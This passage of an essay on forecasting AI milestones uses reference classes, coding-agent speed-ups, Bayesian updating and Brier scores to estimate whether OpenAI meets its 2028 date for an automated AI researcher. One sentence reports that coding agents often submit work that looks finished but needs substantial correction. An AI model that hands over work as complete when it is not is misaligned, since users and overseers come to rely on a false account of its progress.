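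OpenAI asked research staff what they would trade for coding agents, and the median respondent would give up 30% of their team's computing power. If someone would be equally happy with 70% of the computing power plus agents or all of it without them, they value agents about as much as 43% more computing power. That much extra computing power would probably speed up research by less than 43%, since ideas and staff time also limit progress.

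One reason for caution is that agents don't speed up every kind of work. In September, OpenAI predicted that the tasks hardest to automate would take up a growing share of researchers' effort and become the bottleneck, and that computing power might matter more as other limits eased. If coding takes 60% of a project's time and agents make it five times as fast, the whole project goes 1.9 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, the project would go only 2.5 times as fast.

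Agents already help more with some steps than others. TechRadar reports that researchers can now test experimental tools in one day instead of several. It also reports that agents still struggle to plan experiments and often submit work that looks finished but needs substantial correction.

OpenAI may also have counted on the speed-up when it chose the date. If its planners assumed that AI would double the pace of research and AI raises it by only 70%, the project will still be late. DARPA's planners in 1983 similarly counted on much faster computers for their driverless vehicle. Only a speed-up larger than the planners expected makes an announced date more likely, and OpenAI hasn't published what speed-up it assumed.

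Base rates are therefore still a useful starting point, but the evidence of acceleration supports using a lower typical ratio or a wider spread than for ordinary projects. That evidence would be stronger if outsiders measured the pace at OpenAI as METR did at Anthropic.

### People work harder towards an announced goal

Announcing a date can also make a lab more likely to meet it. *OpenAI's September 2026 Deadline for an AI Research Intern Is Six Months* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, reports that OpenAI has refocused its entire research operation on building an AI researcher. Staff who know the date can drop other projects, and managers can give the work more chips.

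Most projects in the reference classes also had official deadlines and managers who wanted to meet them, so the ratio of 1.4 already includes any benefit from these. A forecaster should adjust only for effort beyond what a weapons programme or a large IT project would get. If OpenAI's concentration on the goal reduces the typical ratio from 1.4 to 1.2, the chance of success by March 2028 rises from 20% to 29%.

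Extra effort can also go into meeting the wording of a goal rather than its purpose, as it did when Martin Marietta prepared its vehicle for DARPA's demonstrations. And a company can withdraw the effort, as OpenAI did when it closed its Superalignment team less than a year after announcing a four-year goal.

### When to move away from the base rate

Once a forecaster has a base rate, she can adjust it for features of the particular announcement. *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's Major Roadworks Projects* (2017) puts adjustments after the comparison with past projects, so the forecaster has an estimate before anyone argues that this project is special.

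*Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018) warns that adjustments without objective evidence may bring back the optimism the method was meant to remove. Flyvbjerg's similar rule for road and rail budgets lets planners add less than the standard amount only if they have evidence that they estimate significantly better than the planners of earlier projects. If the evidence shows that they estimate worse, they should add more.

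The announcer's record is the most obvious evidence of this kind, but a short record should count for little. A forecaster can treat the 20% base rate as if it came from ten projects, two of which were on time. If a company has met one of two comparable dates, the combined estimate is three out of twelve, or 25%. Only one of OpenAI's long-range research dates has fallen due, the one for the intern, and the Bayesian update already includes it. OpenAI's punctual product releases came weeks or months after it announced them, so they belong to a different class.

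Planners who deliberately give early dates have no interest in a more accurate method, so Flyvbjerg recommends independent reviews and penalties for misleading forecasts. An outside forecaster who uses past overruns doesn't need to know whether a planner is dishonest or only optimistic, because the overruns reflect both. Adjusting again for incentives would count them twice, so she should lower the probability further only if the AI company has more to gain from an early date, or less to lose from missing it, than defence contractors did.

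The further away an announced date is, the later the project is likely to finish. At the typical ratio of 1.4, a 29-month plan finishes almost 12 months late and a 6-month plan between two and three months late. The formula gives both plans the same chance of finishing on time, which is probably too low for the shorter one, because AI companies have a better record with dates a few months ahead. If OpenAI confirms its date again in late 2027, when only a few months are left, forecasters should treat that as a new announcement with a better base rate.

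Finally, a vague milestone has a different probability for each way of reading it. Pachocki said people would set the 2028 researcher's goals, while Fortune (2026) describes a system that could set its own research questions. A forecaster might give the first version a 35% chance and the second, harder one 10%. If she publishes 28% without saying which version she means, nobody can tell afterwards whether she was right.

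She should take the same care when checking her answer against a prediction market. The Information reported that traders on Kalshi and Polymarket gave OpenAI an 11% to 15% chance of announcing AGI in the following year. Those traders were predicting what the company would say rather than what its AI could do, and for a different date and milestone, so their odds can't confirm or refute an estimate for March 2028.

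### A short procedure, and how to score it

1. Copy the milestone and date as first announced. Write down which reading of the milestone the forecast is about and who will judge it.
2. List the reference classes and their weights before calculating anything.
3. Calculate the chance of finishing on time, then multiply it by the chance that the goal survives unchanged.
4. Adjust for the announcer's record and incentives, the distance of the date and any unexpected speed-up. Record the evidence for each adjustment.
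5. Update by Bayes' rule when a milestone falls due, and count each piece of evidence only once.
6. Publish probabilities for several dates.

When the date arrives, the forecaster can grade the forecast with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the result (1 for success, 0 for failure). A lower score is better. Someone who gave OpenAI a 28% chance will score 0.08 if the company misses the date and 0.52 if it succeeds. Someone who said 50% will score 0.25 either way. If OpenAI has abandoned or redefined the goal, the original milestone counts as missed, because the forecast included that possibility.

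A forecaster should score the later dates as well. If OpenAI builds its researcher, the inputs above give an 80% chance that it arrives between August 2027 and March 2032. A forecaster who publishes many such ranges can count how often the result falls outside them, which should be one time in five. Kahneman and Tversky report that people tend to make such ranges too narrow. When experimenters asked for ranges that had a 98% chance of containing the right answer, the answer typically fell outside more than 25% of the time.

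Weather forecasters were an exception, because their ranges for the next day's temperature were about as reliable as the forecasters claimed. Kahneman and Tversky attribute this to constant practice and quick feedback. Nobody can get that practice from AGI roadmaps, so a forecaster should also predict nearer events, such as model releases, data-centre openings and companies' published safety goals.

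A forecaster will need many dates with known outcomes to check whether her probabilities are well calibrated. If she gives 20 independent dates a 25% chance each, she should expect five to be met, but even with perfect calibration, the number met would be anywhere from two to eight about 93% of the time.
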